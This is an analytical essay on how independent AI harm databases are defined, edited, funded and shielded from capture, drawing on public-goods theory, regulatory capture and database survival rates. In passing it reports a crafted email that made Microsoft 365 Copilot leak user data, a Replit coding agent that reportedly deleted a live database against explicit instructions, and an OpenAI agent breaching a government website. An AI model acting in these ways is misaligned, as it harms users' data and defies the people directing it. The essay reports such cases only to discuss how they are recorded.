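# Keeping independent AI harm databases funded, neutral and free from capture

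## What AI harm repositories are and what it takes to run one

An AI harm repository is a collection of records of AI incidents, hazards or flaws, maintained for use by people outside the organization that runs it. Aviation and computer security have had comparable collections for decades, but the AI ones are young. The best known, the AI Incident Database, grew out of "a humble spreadsheet" from 2018, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Sean McGregor directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, the nonprofit behind the database. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that the database's users now include central banks, intergovernmental organizations, compliance start-ups and academics.

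The repositories that keep this public record differ in who pays for them, who controls them and who could close them. Much depends on details that look clerical, such as how the operator words a definition, where the news articles come from and who merges duplicates.

### Incidents, hazards and flaws

An incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm; some repositories also count events that nearly caused harm. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A flaw is a condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. McGregor chose the word "incident" by elimination. "Accidents" and "failures" leave out intentional harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" are not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" are too specific.

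Operators differ on what separates a flaw from an incident. In June 2025, security researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Nobody documented harm to a customer. The weakness was a flaw by any definition, but whether the event was an incident depends on the operator's rules.

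*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists the Copilot exploit in its catalog of failures and exploits involving AI agents, and codes it as "demonstrated" rather than realized. It contrasts the exploit with a case from the following month, when a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The Copilot exploit would not count as an incident at the AI Incident Database. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) accepts near harm only where something outside the system interrupted a real chain of events, such as a bank employee who stops a transfer to a voice-cloning scammer. It classifies a proof of concept with no real target as an "issue", meaning harm that has yet to happen.

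The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event an "incident" only if it actually harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Under its definition, the exploit is a hazard. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository uses a looser definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as covering a public event that "causes or potentially causes harm", so the exploit could enter as a full incident. The European Union's AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident", so the exploit does not qualify.

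Different repositories can therefore class the same event as an incident, an issue, a hazard or none of these, so a count of "AI incidents" means little unless the reader knows which repository produced it.

### How records arrive

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both draw on public sources such as press reports and accept submissions from anyone, and human editors decide what becomes a record. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database in spring 2026. By September, the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page showed incident numbers up to 1697, though these are identifiers, not a count.

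Software does this work at the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. About 1,000 AI-related events a day go on to the OECD.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.
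3. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the most common label among them wins.
4. A third model writes the title, summary and harm type from three articles by different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten most similar events already on file, and the third model judges whether the new one belongs with any of them.

All three models in the published description come from OpenAI. The OECD adds that it does not independently verify the third-party information.

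The method scales to thousands of entries. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in spring 2026, and by late November it listed about 19,290 incidents and hazards combined. Some entries are strange, however. After an automatic landing system brought a plane down safely in December 2025, the software labeled a report of the landing an AI incident with a positive outcome (OECD, *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency*, 2025). In November 2026 the monitor carried two entries, dated the same day, on what looks like a single case of Nvidia chips smuggled to China, one labeled an incident and the other a hazard. Google's plan to put data center satellites into orbit was also labeled a hazard, with a summary stating that no AI-related harm had occurred. A few odd entries do not establish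 an error rate, but they do show that a careful definition guarantees little about how the software applies it.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's records by cause and by seven domains of risk. This costs little because a language model can do the labeling. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a tool built for this purpose. If the AI Incident Database stopped operating, the tracker would have nothing new to label.

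Most of the remaining records are not public. MITRE, a US nonprofit that operates research centers for the federal government, runs a program in which companies share anonymized accounts of AI incidents with each other. Regulators hold the files that the law requires companies to send them, and Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the European nor the Californian rules require publication. Outsiders cannot tell how large either collection is.

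### One report, from submission to publication

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC published a story about a patient whose doctor used an AI "scribe" to transcribe an appointment. The software falsely noted in the medical record that the patient took psychedelic mushrooms. A month later the story was in the AI Incident Database as Incident 1695. Atherton and McGregor's guide, dated October 2026 but largely describing existing practice, lets readers trace the work behind such an entry.

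Somebody first has to notice an article and submit it. The submitter enters the address, title, author, dates and full text, and says whether the article describes an incident or an issue. A tool can fetch the text automatically, but Atherton and McGregor want it checked against the source because fetched text includes menus and advertisements and sometimes omits content. A small number of volunteers do much of this work. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of those contributors submit what they happen to read about rather than searching systematically. Harm that no journalist covered, or that nobody recognized as an AI failure, is rarely submitted, however fair the editors are.

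An editor then reviews the submission by asking five questions:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can one identify an AI system?
- Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without it?
- Is there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

The scribe case passes fairly easily, but the fourth question is usually the hard one. The incident collection excludes a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on, but includes a fabricated citation once a lawyer files it in court. The editor has to decide which cases between these two matter, and that takes time from someone trained to decide consistently.

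Next the editor looks for earlier reports of the same event, searching by system, place, people and alternative spellings. If the event is already recorded, the editor adds the new article, lawsuit or regulator's inquiry to that record. A new event gets a new number. Telling the two apart often takes judgment. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped to accuse families of fraud. The scandal could count as one incident or as one for every family, and nobody can date its beginning or end with confidence.

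Merging duplicate records is tedious, but skipping it causes problems for whoever uses the data. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate records and had 487 after their curator reviewed every proposed match. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article is likely to become a separate entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, they got 77 results for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, three individual cases remained.

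The editor then classifies the incident by recording who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it, who suffered harm and which product was involved. A company's name enters the public record at this point, and Atherton and McGregor do not allow editors to guess that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google built a tool merely because those firms are common suppliers. Finer analysis by type of harm or technical cause takes much more work. For the harm taxonomy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review the result, and a random sample gets a further check, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page. Paeth and colleagues found that annotators still disagreed, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed. When the database held more than 750 incidents, only 214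 had been classified this way.

Before publication, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. ABC's headline described an error that left a patient "devastated", while the database's title states that the scribe "reportedly" added a false claim. Cautious wording matters because the database records allegations and does not investigate them. The title also names the patient. Under the guide, editors may name a harmed person who is central to the event or has spoken out, but should otherwise prefer a general class of people.

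After publishing a record, editors attach later reports, correct tags and merge duplicate company names. These changes can raise or lower a firm's incident count even when no new incident has occurred. If new reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify or remove the record.

All this determines how quickly the database grows. It added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The OECD says its monitor detects about 30 incidents and hazards a day, a rate that adds 108 entries in about four days.

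Besides editing, McGregor's list of expenses covers the database server, the programming interface that lets other software read the data, email notifications, code maintenance, and work on the method. Some of these costs rise with use, but free downloads bring in no revenue. In November 2025, users, and possibly automated agents, transferred enough data to download the complete database nearly 80,000 times. In December, traffic exceeded the servers' free capacity and the hosting bill spiked.

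### The parties and the three tests

Five parties have a stake in a repository. The operator runs it and decides what goes in. The funder is any sponsor, subscriber or government whose money it depends on. Contributors send material, users rely on the result, and companies named in the records have an interest in how they are described. McGregor points out that information about accidents is useful for both safety and product liability claims, which makes collecting it politically difficult.

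One organization can hold several of these positions. Governments pay for repositories, use them, and deploy AI systems that end up in them. Compliance firms build products on incident data and are the AI Incident Database's preferred sponsors. The OECD's published method uses OpenAI's models. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website, and the software labeled it an incident, which is unfavorable to OpenAI. One label is weak evidence for or against bias, and an outsider would want to know who checks the others.

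Three separate tests apply to any arrangement for running a repository. The first is survival, meaning that the records stay available, and somebody keeps adding to and correcting them, when a funder or the operator leaves. The second is neutrality, meaning that the operator admits, classifies and publishes records by the same rules whoever is named in them. The third is the absence of capture, meaning that no interested party has lasting influence that bends the rules, the records or access to them in its favor.

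A repository can pass one of these tests and fail another. Volunteers may keep an archive neutral through scrupulous editing but have to close it when the money runs out. An industry association could fund a database for thirty years but keep its members' worst cases out, so the database would survive without being neutral or free from capture. Neutrality can also fail without any interested party's influence, which may be how the Nvidia smuggling affair came to have two inconsistent labels.

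Capture is hardest to detect when a database's records look impeccable. A sponsor can capture a database without changing any entries if it can steer which features get built or see the data before its competitors do. The AI Incident Database has offered sponsors "direct input into the development of the database" along with early and guaranteed access. Such an offer is not capture, and might never become so with many small sponsors, but capture would be harder to rule out with one large sponsor.

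A repository's survival depends on its design as well as its income. Anyone can download the whole AI Incident Database, and its code has an open-source license, according to its *Contact and Follow* page. If the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, closed, another group could republish the existing records, though it would still have to find editors. The OECD's monitor doesn't allow bulk downloads, so Mengesha and colleagues had to assemble their copy of one part of it from batches of up to 100 results.

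## Theory: why a free shared record is hard to fund and easy to influence

Free bulk downloads make a repository easier to rescue, but they also take away the most obvious way to pay for it, which is charging for access. Economists have long studied this problem in public goods such as street lighting and national defense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good as non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it. An openly published incident record nearly meets both conditions, although heavy traffic raises the hosting bill.

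### A thousand users and no buyer

Suppose 1,000 organizations each gain $2,000 a year from a repository that costs $500,000 a year to run. Together they gain $2 million, four times the cost. If they split the bill equally, each would pay $500 and come out $1,500 ahead. But no single organization has a reason to spend $500,000 on something worth $2,000 to it.

Asking each of them for only $500 doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the repository's value rises in proportion to its budget. One organization's $500 then pays for a thousandth of the work, which creates $2,000 of value across all users, but only $2 of that goes to the organization that paid. A finance director who considers only her own organization's return will decline, whatever the others do. If all 1,000 finance directors do the same, the repository closes and every organization loses the $2,000 of value it would have received.

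This is the free rider problem. Garrett Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025), lists three conditions that produce it: each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, a member probably loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's choice has little effect on anyone else's. The invented repository meets all three. The philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow because each knows that the project fails without him, but a thousand cannot because each looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". The economist Mancur Olson built *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) around the same observation about group size.

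People contribute somewhat more than the arithmetic predicts, as the AI Incident Database's volunteers show. But goodwill tends to fade as groups grow, and Cullity adds that people dislike being the "sucker" who pays while others ride free. An assurance contract solves part of this problem. The operator collects pledges and charges nobody unless they reach $500,000, so no one pays for a repository that never opens. An organization that expects the others to reach the target still does best by not pledging.

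But if one large user among the 1,000 gained $600,000 a year, it would profit even if it paid the whole bill. Olson, as Michael Nielsen explains, called this a form of exploitation, because the small users benefit from what the large one pays for. With a harm repository, though, the small users might have more to worry about than the large one, because a sole funder can leave or ask for something in return.

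Neylon (2017), in *Sustaining Scholarly Infrastructures through Collective Action*, applied Olson's theory to research databases and found three ways to pay for a public good used by a large group:

- Compulsion. A government taxes everyone, or a research funder takes a slice of its budget before it awards grants.
- A by-product. Publishers join Crossref so that they can register permanent identifiers for their articles, and everyone else gets a free catalog of publications as a result.
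- A small group of large payers. The Wellcome Trust and the UK's Medical Research Council were the main drivers of Europe PMC, a free archive of biomedical articles, and the consortium had 27 funders by 2016. Many smaller funders never contribute.

Neylon predicts that every lasting open infrastructure for research will turn out to rely on one of these or a mixture. He compares Crossref with ORCID, which issues identifiers to researchers. A few publishers dominate their market, so they agreed to back both services fairly quickly. Universities stood to gain most from ORCID but joined slowly because there are thousands of them. By the same reasoning, the easiest group to organize behind an AI harm repository would be a handful of large AI developers, whose products its records describe.

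### What charging for access solves and what it destroys

An operator can make people pay by putting the data behind a login, which turns a public good into what economists call a club good. In the example, 600 organizations paying $1,000 a year would raise $600,000. That would cover the costs with $100,000 left over, and each subscriber would still be $1,000 better off. Subscriptions can keep a database running, as they did for a plant genome database after its public grant ended.

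Now suppose the other 400 are newsrooms, charities and university groups that would gain just as much but have no budget. They lose $800,000 of value a year, although serving them would have cost almost nothing. The operator must also pay to keep non-payers out, and Neylon notes that this gets harder as the club grows and members share what they have bought.

A harm repository that charged for access would lose some submissions as well as readers, because many submissions come from people who use it. Researchers who didn't subscribe could no longer check whether the editors treat companies alike. Nobody could lawfully republish the records if the operator failed. The operator would also have a reason to prefer the cases that subscribers want, which in practice could mean more material for compliance departments and less on, say, welfare claimants.

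The alternative is to keep the records free and sell something else. Neylon suggests training, access to meetings, or benefits like those musicians sell to fans on Patreon, such as early access and a say in priorities. A harm repository that sells these Patreon-style benefits, as the AI Incident Database has offered to do, risks capture. Training, technical support and a guaranteed data connection carry less risk because they don't affect what goes into the database or who sees it first.

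### What fisheries can teach a database

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying groups that had overcome the free rider problem, mostly fishers, farmers and herders who had shared a resource for a long time without selling it off or handing it to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features shared by the lasting arrangements. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* summarizes them. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed roughly a hundred studies of other commons, and about two thirds supported her principles.

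Half of the list is mainly meant to stop people from taking too much. Ostrom's groups drew clear boundaries around the resource and its users, and tied each person's share to the labor or money they put in. Their monitors answered to the users, and penalties for cheating started low and then rose. Readers of a database need little of this, because copying a record doesn't use it up, but the same rules make sense for contributors. A repository needs rules for what counts as a record and who may edit it, monitors who check the editors' decisions, and penalties that rise for anyone who keeps submitting junk. Tying payments to benefits would also mean charging heavy commercial users more, which is fair but gives them more influence.

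Three other principles apply almost unchanged. Users need a quick, cheap way to settle disputes, such as when a company contests a record. Outside authorities must respect the group's right to make its own rules. In large systems, several layers of organization share the work. For example, one group could cover medical AI and another could cover AI in courts, with both contributing to a common index.

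A harm repository should be wary of copying the remaining principle, that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Fishers may disagree over quotas, but they all want fish next year, whereas a company named in an incident record may be better off if the record disappears. The rules affect that company as much as anyone, but a vote on them would give it a say over how the repository describes its failures. The operator can instead give the company a right of reply and correct errors quickly.

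Ostrom extended her work to information, notably in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), which she edited with Charlotte Hess. In *The Knowledge Commons Framework*, Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison (2017) argue that her method needs changes to fit knowledge. Somebody has to create knowledge before anyone can share it, whereas fish breed by themselves. Its boundaries come from law, secrecy or custom rather than from physical features such as a lake's shore. Sharing it beyond the group that made it often does good, so the group has to decide how to treat outsiders. Members also tend to come together to create a resource, rather than because they live beside one.

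Copying a harm repository's data doesn't use it up, but the repository still depends on limited time and money. An hour that an editor spends on one incident can't be spent on another. The repository is therefore more at risk from nobody making new records than from people overusing the existing ones.

*Governing Knowledge Commons* (2017) draws on 26 case studies and presents free riding as only one difficulty among many. Groups also struggled to agree on definitions, combine data from different places and share credit. Some relied on a trusted leader, and others on formal rules, existing customs or infrastructure built by others. The work avoids firm policy conclusions because its cases vary so much, and 15 of the 26 are medical, so it is more reliable as a list of things to check than as a set of instructions.

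### Why small, organized interests get their way

Olson's reasoning also explains why a shared record is easy to influence. He argued that small, tightly organized groups tend to prevail over large, loosely connected ones. Suppose a narrower inclusion rule would save ten AI developers $50,000 each a year in lost contracts and legal costs, but make the records worth $600 a year less to each of the same 1,000 users. The users would lose $600,000 in total and the developers would gain $500,000, so the rule would do more harm than good. But $50,000 is enough to pay a lawyer to attend a consultation on the rule, while a user would probably spend more than $600 in staff time on a careful reply.

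The economist George Stigler built a theory of regulation on this imbalance in 1971. He argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because governments can give them subsidies or keep out competitors. The theory needs some adjustment here, since the operator of a repository cannot fine or license anybody. But the operator does control what a regulator, journalist or plaintiff's lawyer finds when searching for a company's name.

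In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss require more proof of capture than a decision that suits an industry. The accuser has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused at least some of it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where regulation still helps, but less than it should.

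A published editorial guide makes part of this proof easier, because outsiders can check records from before and after a change against it. Intent is much harder to show, since the evidence is usually in emails and phone calls. Lenient records could also come from thin press coverage, tired volunteers or poor software.

Companies can influence a database without an obvious plot. James Kwak, in the same volume, describes cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, admire them or move in the same circles. An editor who hopes to work at an AI company might start to write "unexpected behavior" where an outsider would write "failure", without being asked. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described information capture, in which companies send an agency so much technical material that hardly anyone else can follow the argument. A developer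 could do this to a small repository by answering every record with forty pages of accurate logs.

### How a company could bend a database

These theories suggest eight channels of influence over how a repository is run. Each leaves some sign that an outsider could look for.

| Channel | How an interested party could use it | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion rules | Press for a rule that admits an event only after a court ruling or the company's confirmation | After the rule changes, one company's share of new records falls but its share of press reports does not |
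| Definitions | Narrow "harm" or "AI system" so that a product falls outside | New wording that matches a company's or trade association's submission |
| Classification | Seek milder labels, or shift blame from the developer to the user | Coders who cannot see company names choose harsher labels than the editors did |
| Delay | Ask repeatedly for more time to comment | A longer gap between submission and publication for funders than for other companies |
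| Early access | See drafts before the public and competitors do | Edits that favor the company between the preview and publication |
| Appointments | Fill board seats, lend staff or hire editors | Board members' employers, and the jobs that editors take next |
| Licensing | Obtain terms that stop critics from copying or republishing records | New restrictions soon after a sponsor arrives, or refusals that fall mostly on critics |
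| Threat to withdraw money | Link renewal of funding to a particular decision | Softened or deleted records shortly before a renewal date |

All of these signs can have innocent explanations. An editor may change jobs because the repository pays badly, and a complicated case takes longer to check whoever is involved. A sign is therefore a reason to ask for documents. Outsiders can't see most of the signs unless the operator shares dated versions of the rules, submission dates and a list of who receives drafts.

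The threat to withdraw money is the hardest channel of influence to observe because nobody has to state it. An operator who gets half of the budget from one company can easily calculate, without being told, how much money an unwelcome record might cost. We return later to the evidence on how often sponsorship coincides with favorable results.

### Measuring dependence on funders

Funder concentration is the sum of the squared shares of income. If *s* is the fraction that each of *n* funders provides, then

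C = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

One way to measure funding concentration is to square each funder's share of income and add the results. Economists use the same formula to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. A single funder gives 1² = 1, while five equal funders give 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. Squaring the shares gives large funders extra weight, so the measure reflects dominance that a simple count of funders hides. A repository that gets half its income from one sponsor and a tenth from each of five others has six funders but a concentration of 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30. Dividing 1 by that figure gives about 3.3, so the repository is roughly as concentrated as one with three or four equal funders.

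The largest share also determines how big a reserve the operator needs. A funder that provides half of a $600,000 annual budget pays $300,000 a year. If it leaves and costs stay the same, a $300,000 reserve covers the gap for twelve months. With five equal funders, each pays $120,000 a year, and the same reserve would cover the loss of one for thirty months. If all funding stopped at once, the reserve would last six months. A reserve gives the operator time to find another funder and makes it easier to refuse an unreasonable request from a current one.

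The index has a serious weakness, however, because it ignores interests that funders share. Five AI developers that each provide a fifth of the income produce the same 0.2 as five unrelated funders with equal shares. The developers are rivals, and each would probably be happy to see the others' failures on record, so the mix gives some protection against favors for one firm. It gives almost none against rules that suit them all, such as leaving out near misses or blaming users by default. They wouldn't need to conspire, since each would push for such rules on its own. A downturn in the industry could also make all five cut their payments in the same year.

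A simple correction is to add the shares of funders with the same interest before squaring. If three AI developers, a charitable foundation and a government each pay a fifth of the funding, the squared shares sum to 0.2 when each funder is counted separately, and to 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44 when the developers are counted as one. Deciding who shares an interest takes judgment, particularly for a foundation whose wealth comes from AI stock, so an operator would do well to publish both figures.

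### The Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure

Organizations that run free services for researchers have tried to turn concerns of this kind into rules. Geoffrey Bilder, Jennifer Lin and Cameron Neylon wrote the first version of the Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure (POSI) in 2015. Bilder (2025), in *Comments on Proposed POSI 2.0 Revisions*, calls them a "Ulysses Pact", in which an organization binds itself early so that it cannot later exploit the people who depend on it. The current version, 2.0 (POSI, 2025), has twenty commitments. The first seven in the table deal with governance, the next eight with money and people, and the last five with what happens if things go wrong. The adopters explain the reasons for some of the commitments, and the reasons for the others can be inferred from their wording.

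| Commitment | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Coverage across the scholarly enterprise | The service favors one field, country or kind of institution |
| Stakeholder governance | A narrow group decides against the community's interests |
| Non-discriminatory participation | Existing members shut others out |
| Transparent governance | People gain power through appointments nobody else can follow |
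| No self-interested lobbying | The operator uses the law to entrench its own position |
| Living will | Closure strands the data, or an unsuitable successor takes over |
| Regular review of purpose | The organization continues after the need for it has gone |
| Transparent operations | Outsiders cannot see the finances, fees or plans |
| Time-limited funds only for time-limited work | Core services stop when a grant ends |
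| Surplus | An operator that only covers its costs cannot adapt |
| Reserves guided by policy | A sudden loss forces a disorderly closure |
| Mission-consistent revenue | The operator earns money in ways that undermine its purpose |
| Revenue from services, not data | The operator locks up community data to sell it |
| Recognition of volunteer labor | Plans ignore unpaid work that may not continue |
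| Transition planning | The organization collapses when a key person leaves |
| Open source | Nobody else can run the software |
| Open and secure data | A successor cannot copy the records, or private data leaks |
| Available and preserved content | Data is "open" but nobody can actually obtain it |
| Patent non-assertion | The operator uses patents to block a replacement |
| Open standards | Moving to another system is too difficult |

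Bilder relies most on open data, open software and the promise on patents. Together they let the community "fork" a service, meaning copy it and run it under new management, which leaves little reason to attempt a hostile takeover. Forks have worked for large software projects, such as MariaDB, which was forked from MySQL, although the new group cannot take the domain name, trademarks or private data. Bilder also defends large reserves. Under the original principles, the suggested reserve was a year's worth, compared with the three to six months that is conventional elsewhere. He thinks even a year is probably too short, because users need time to rebuild whatever they have connected to the service.

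The principles do more to help an organisation survive than to protect it from capture. None of the twenty commitments limits the share of income that one funder may provide or keeps funders off the board. Stakeholder governance could even give the companies that a harm repository describes a say in running it. Bilder concedes that nobody has good examples of governance that cannot be subverted. He also warns that companies can dominate the committees that write technical standards and make the standards too complex for small nonprofits to keep up with. An industry-led standard for reporting AI incidents could exclude small nonprofits in the same way, even if it were formally open to everyone.

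POSI's list of adopters includes thirty organizations or initiatives, none of which is an AI harm repository. Each grades itself, with no outside auditor. COUNTER, which sets standards for counting how often people use online publications, rates open source amber in the summary table of its *Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure* (2026) but green in the text. OAPEN's *POSI self-audit* (2025), which covers a library of free academic books and a related directory called DOAB, has a similar mismatch over transition planning. An independent auditor would probably have caught these small slips. Four adopters list only one audit each, from 2022 or earlier.

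The audits are still informative where organizations admit weaknesses, since they have little reason to invent them. Organizations have the most trouble with the living will. DataCite (2026), which registers identifiers for research data, rated its own as partly complete in 2021 and again in 2026. COUNTER's director has an outline, but the board has not yet approved it. OAPEN has gone further, with an agreement that the national library of the Netherlands will preserve its books and keep them free to read if OAPEN closes. DOAB still had no such plan in 2025.

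The organizations' finances vary. COUNTER aims for eighteen months of reserves, and OAPEN wants at least twelve but has not reached that level. DataCite builds its reserves slowly because German law generally requires nonprofits to spend income within two years. OpenAIRE (2026), a European open science organization, reports reserves for three years even though outside funding pays for its main activities. Most of OAPEN's income comes from academic libraries that could use its books without paying. It has had a surplus for five consecutive years, so voluntary payment can work, but OAPEN worries about what will happen when library budgets fall.

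A reserve doesn't help much if only one person knows how everything works. COUNTER has a single part-time employee, and one volunteer built and maintains the testing module behind its main checking tool.

The audits also show who holds power. OAPEN states that no payment carries a governance role. By contrast, Knowledge Commons, a platform where academics share their work, has a council on which its member organizations sit alongside its host, Michigan State University. According to the platform's *POSI Audit, 1 May 2025*, the university has a permanent seat and the "sole and exclusive authority" to decide whether to shut the platform down.

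## Counting the dead: how long scientific databases survive

Several of the organizations that adopted POSI have yet to finish a plan for their own closure. This matters because scientific databases often close. Most of the evidence comes from biology, where researchers began putting databases online in the early 1990s, so many have had time to fail. AI harm repositories are too few and too new for anyone to measure how often they close.

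### Biology: about one in twenty each year

*Longevity of Biological Databases* (Attwood, Agit and Ellis, 2015) tracked the survival of 326 biological databases over 18 years. By the end, more than 60% were "dead" and a further 14% were archives that nobody updated. *Exploring Determinants of Longevity of Biomedical Databases* (Finkelstein, Guarino and colleagues, 2022) gives the combined share of the two groups as 76.7%, which implies that a little over 62% were dead.

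To compare this with studies of other lengths, we need a yearly rate. Dividing 62% by 18 gives 3.4%, which is too low, because each year's closures come out of a smaller group of survivors. If *S* is the share of databases that survive for *t* years, and the risk stays the same throughout, the yearly death rate is

r = 1 − S^(1/t)

After 18 years, 38% of the databases survived, which implies an annual loss rate of r = 1 − 0.38^(1/18) = 0.052, or about 5%. Counting archived databases as dead lowers survival to 23.3% and raises the annual rate to 7.8%. The higher rate is the better guide for AI harm repositories, because a collection that nobody adds to or corrects fails the survival test used here.

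*25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases* (Imker 2018) covered a larger sample, all 1,727 databases that the journal *Nucleic Acids Research* described in its annual database issues between 1991 and 2016. Heidi Imker, of the University of Illinois library, tried the published web addresses by hand over the winter of 2016–17. She counted a database as available if at least one address still gave access to its data. Among databases that first appeared in 2001 or later, availability fell by 3.8 percentage points for each extra year of age. That adds up to 57 points over 15 years, the same loss as if 5.5% of the remaining databases disappeared each year.

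The losses seemed to level off among the oldest databases. Of those that first appeared between 1991 and 2001, 105 (39.5%) still worked. Imker couldn't tell whether the stock of long-lived databases is growing or whether the field can support only about a hundred, with new ones replacing old ones. Even so, old databases kept failing. Imker rechecked the 105 in March 2018, little more than a year later, for *Who Bears the Burden of Long-Lived Molecular Biology Databases?* (2020), and had to drop 12 as dead, broken or discontinued.

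Finkelstein and colleagues checked 518 databases described in articles that another journal, *Database*, published between 2009 and 2016. They counted a database as offline if they could not reach it or if its data were missing, and they searched for databases that had moved. About 35% were offline. The paper gives both April 2020 and April 2021 as the date of the check. If the later date is right, an average of about eight years had passed since publication, and the yearly rate of loss is again about 5%.

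The three counts agree, which is reassuring, but they all cover the same field. Imker and Finkelstein also started from databases that a journal had accepted, so their samples left out the weakest projects. The editors of *Nucleic Acids Research* warned senior authors that neglecting a database would bar them from publishing a new one in the database issue. Operators of AI harm repositories face no comparable threat.

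### Fossil databases and figures that don't add up

Dowding, Dunne and colleagues (2026), in *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases*, found a much higher death rate. They searched in several languages for open databases of fossils and related earth science that researchers ran without a government host, and analyzed 118. They counted a database's life as ending with its last documented update. Where they found no update, they used the last paper that described or cited the database, or the last year in which it was known to be public. A database can therefore be "inactive" by their definition while its website still works.

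According to the main text, nearly half of the databases became inactive within five years. This corresponds to a constant annual loss rate of r = 1 − 0.5^(1/5) = 0.129, or about 13%. But the paper's figures for longer periods conflict. According to the abstract, about 85% of the databases lasted less than 15 years, so about 15% lasted longer. In the main text, only 5% were active for over 15 years, and under 15% survived a full decade.

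The supplement to Dowding and colleagues' paper doesn't support the main text's claim that fewer than 15% of the 118 databases reached ten years. It lists twelve that had been active for 23 years or more, which is already 10% of the total. It also gives a median duration of nine years for 88 of the databases, so at least 44 lasted nine years or longer. If the main text were right, at most 17 databases reached ten years, and at least 27 would have had to stop at exactly nine, which is hard to believe. The abstract's figure is at least possible.

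The difference may come from which databases each figure includes. The median leaves out 30 databases whose first and last known dates are in the same year. Some of these could be datasets that nobody ever meant to maintain. If the "nearly half" includes them, then only about 29 of the other 88 became inactive within five years, or roughly 8% a year instead of 13%. This is a guess, but it would bring the fossil databases into line with the biological ones once those that nobody updates count as dead. The 13% is best treated as a high estimate.

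### Why registries show fewer deaths

Registries, which are directories of repositories, show a far lower closure rate. *Disappearing repositories* (Strecker, Pampel and colleagues, 2023) used re3data, a worldwide registry of research data repositories, and confirmed that 191 of its 3,069 entries in January 2023, or 6.2%, had shut down. That is about 0.6% a year over the eleven years since the registry opened in 2012, though it probably excludes most repositories that closed before then.

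Age explains part of the gap, since a repository that joined the registry in 2021 had only two years in which to close. But even if the average entry had been at risk for just six years, the rate would still be only about 1%, so something else must explain most of the difference.

One likely reason is that editors register only the repositories they know about, and they may never hear of a project that folds after two years. The definition of closure also matters. Strecker and colleagues counted a repository as closed only if re3data gave an end date, so one that stopped without anyone telling the registry still counted as open. So did one that had moved to a new address, or one that kept old data online with no notice of closure. Attwood and colleagues would have classed that last kind as archived.

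The 158 closed repositories with known dates had a median age of 12 years. This figure doesn't predict how long a new repository will last, because it excludes repositories that are still open, some of which will last for decades, and short-lived projects that the registry missed.

In *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion*, Macgregor and Davidson (2026) tested repositories' web addresses instead of relying on recorded end dates. They combined three lists of European repositories, mostly university collections, and found that 824 of 3,751 (22%) were dead. For nine in ten of the dead repositories, the domain name no longer existed. Some of those counted as dead were "zombies", which had reopened at a new address without properly redirecting visitors from the old one.

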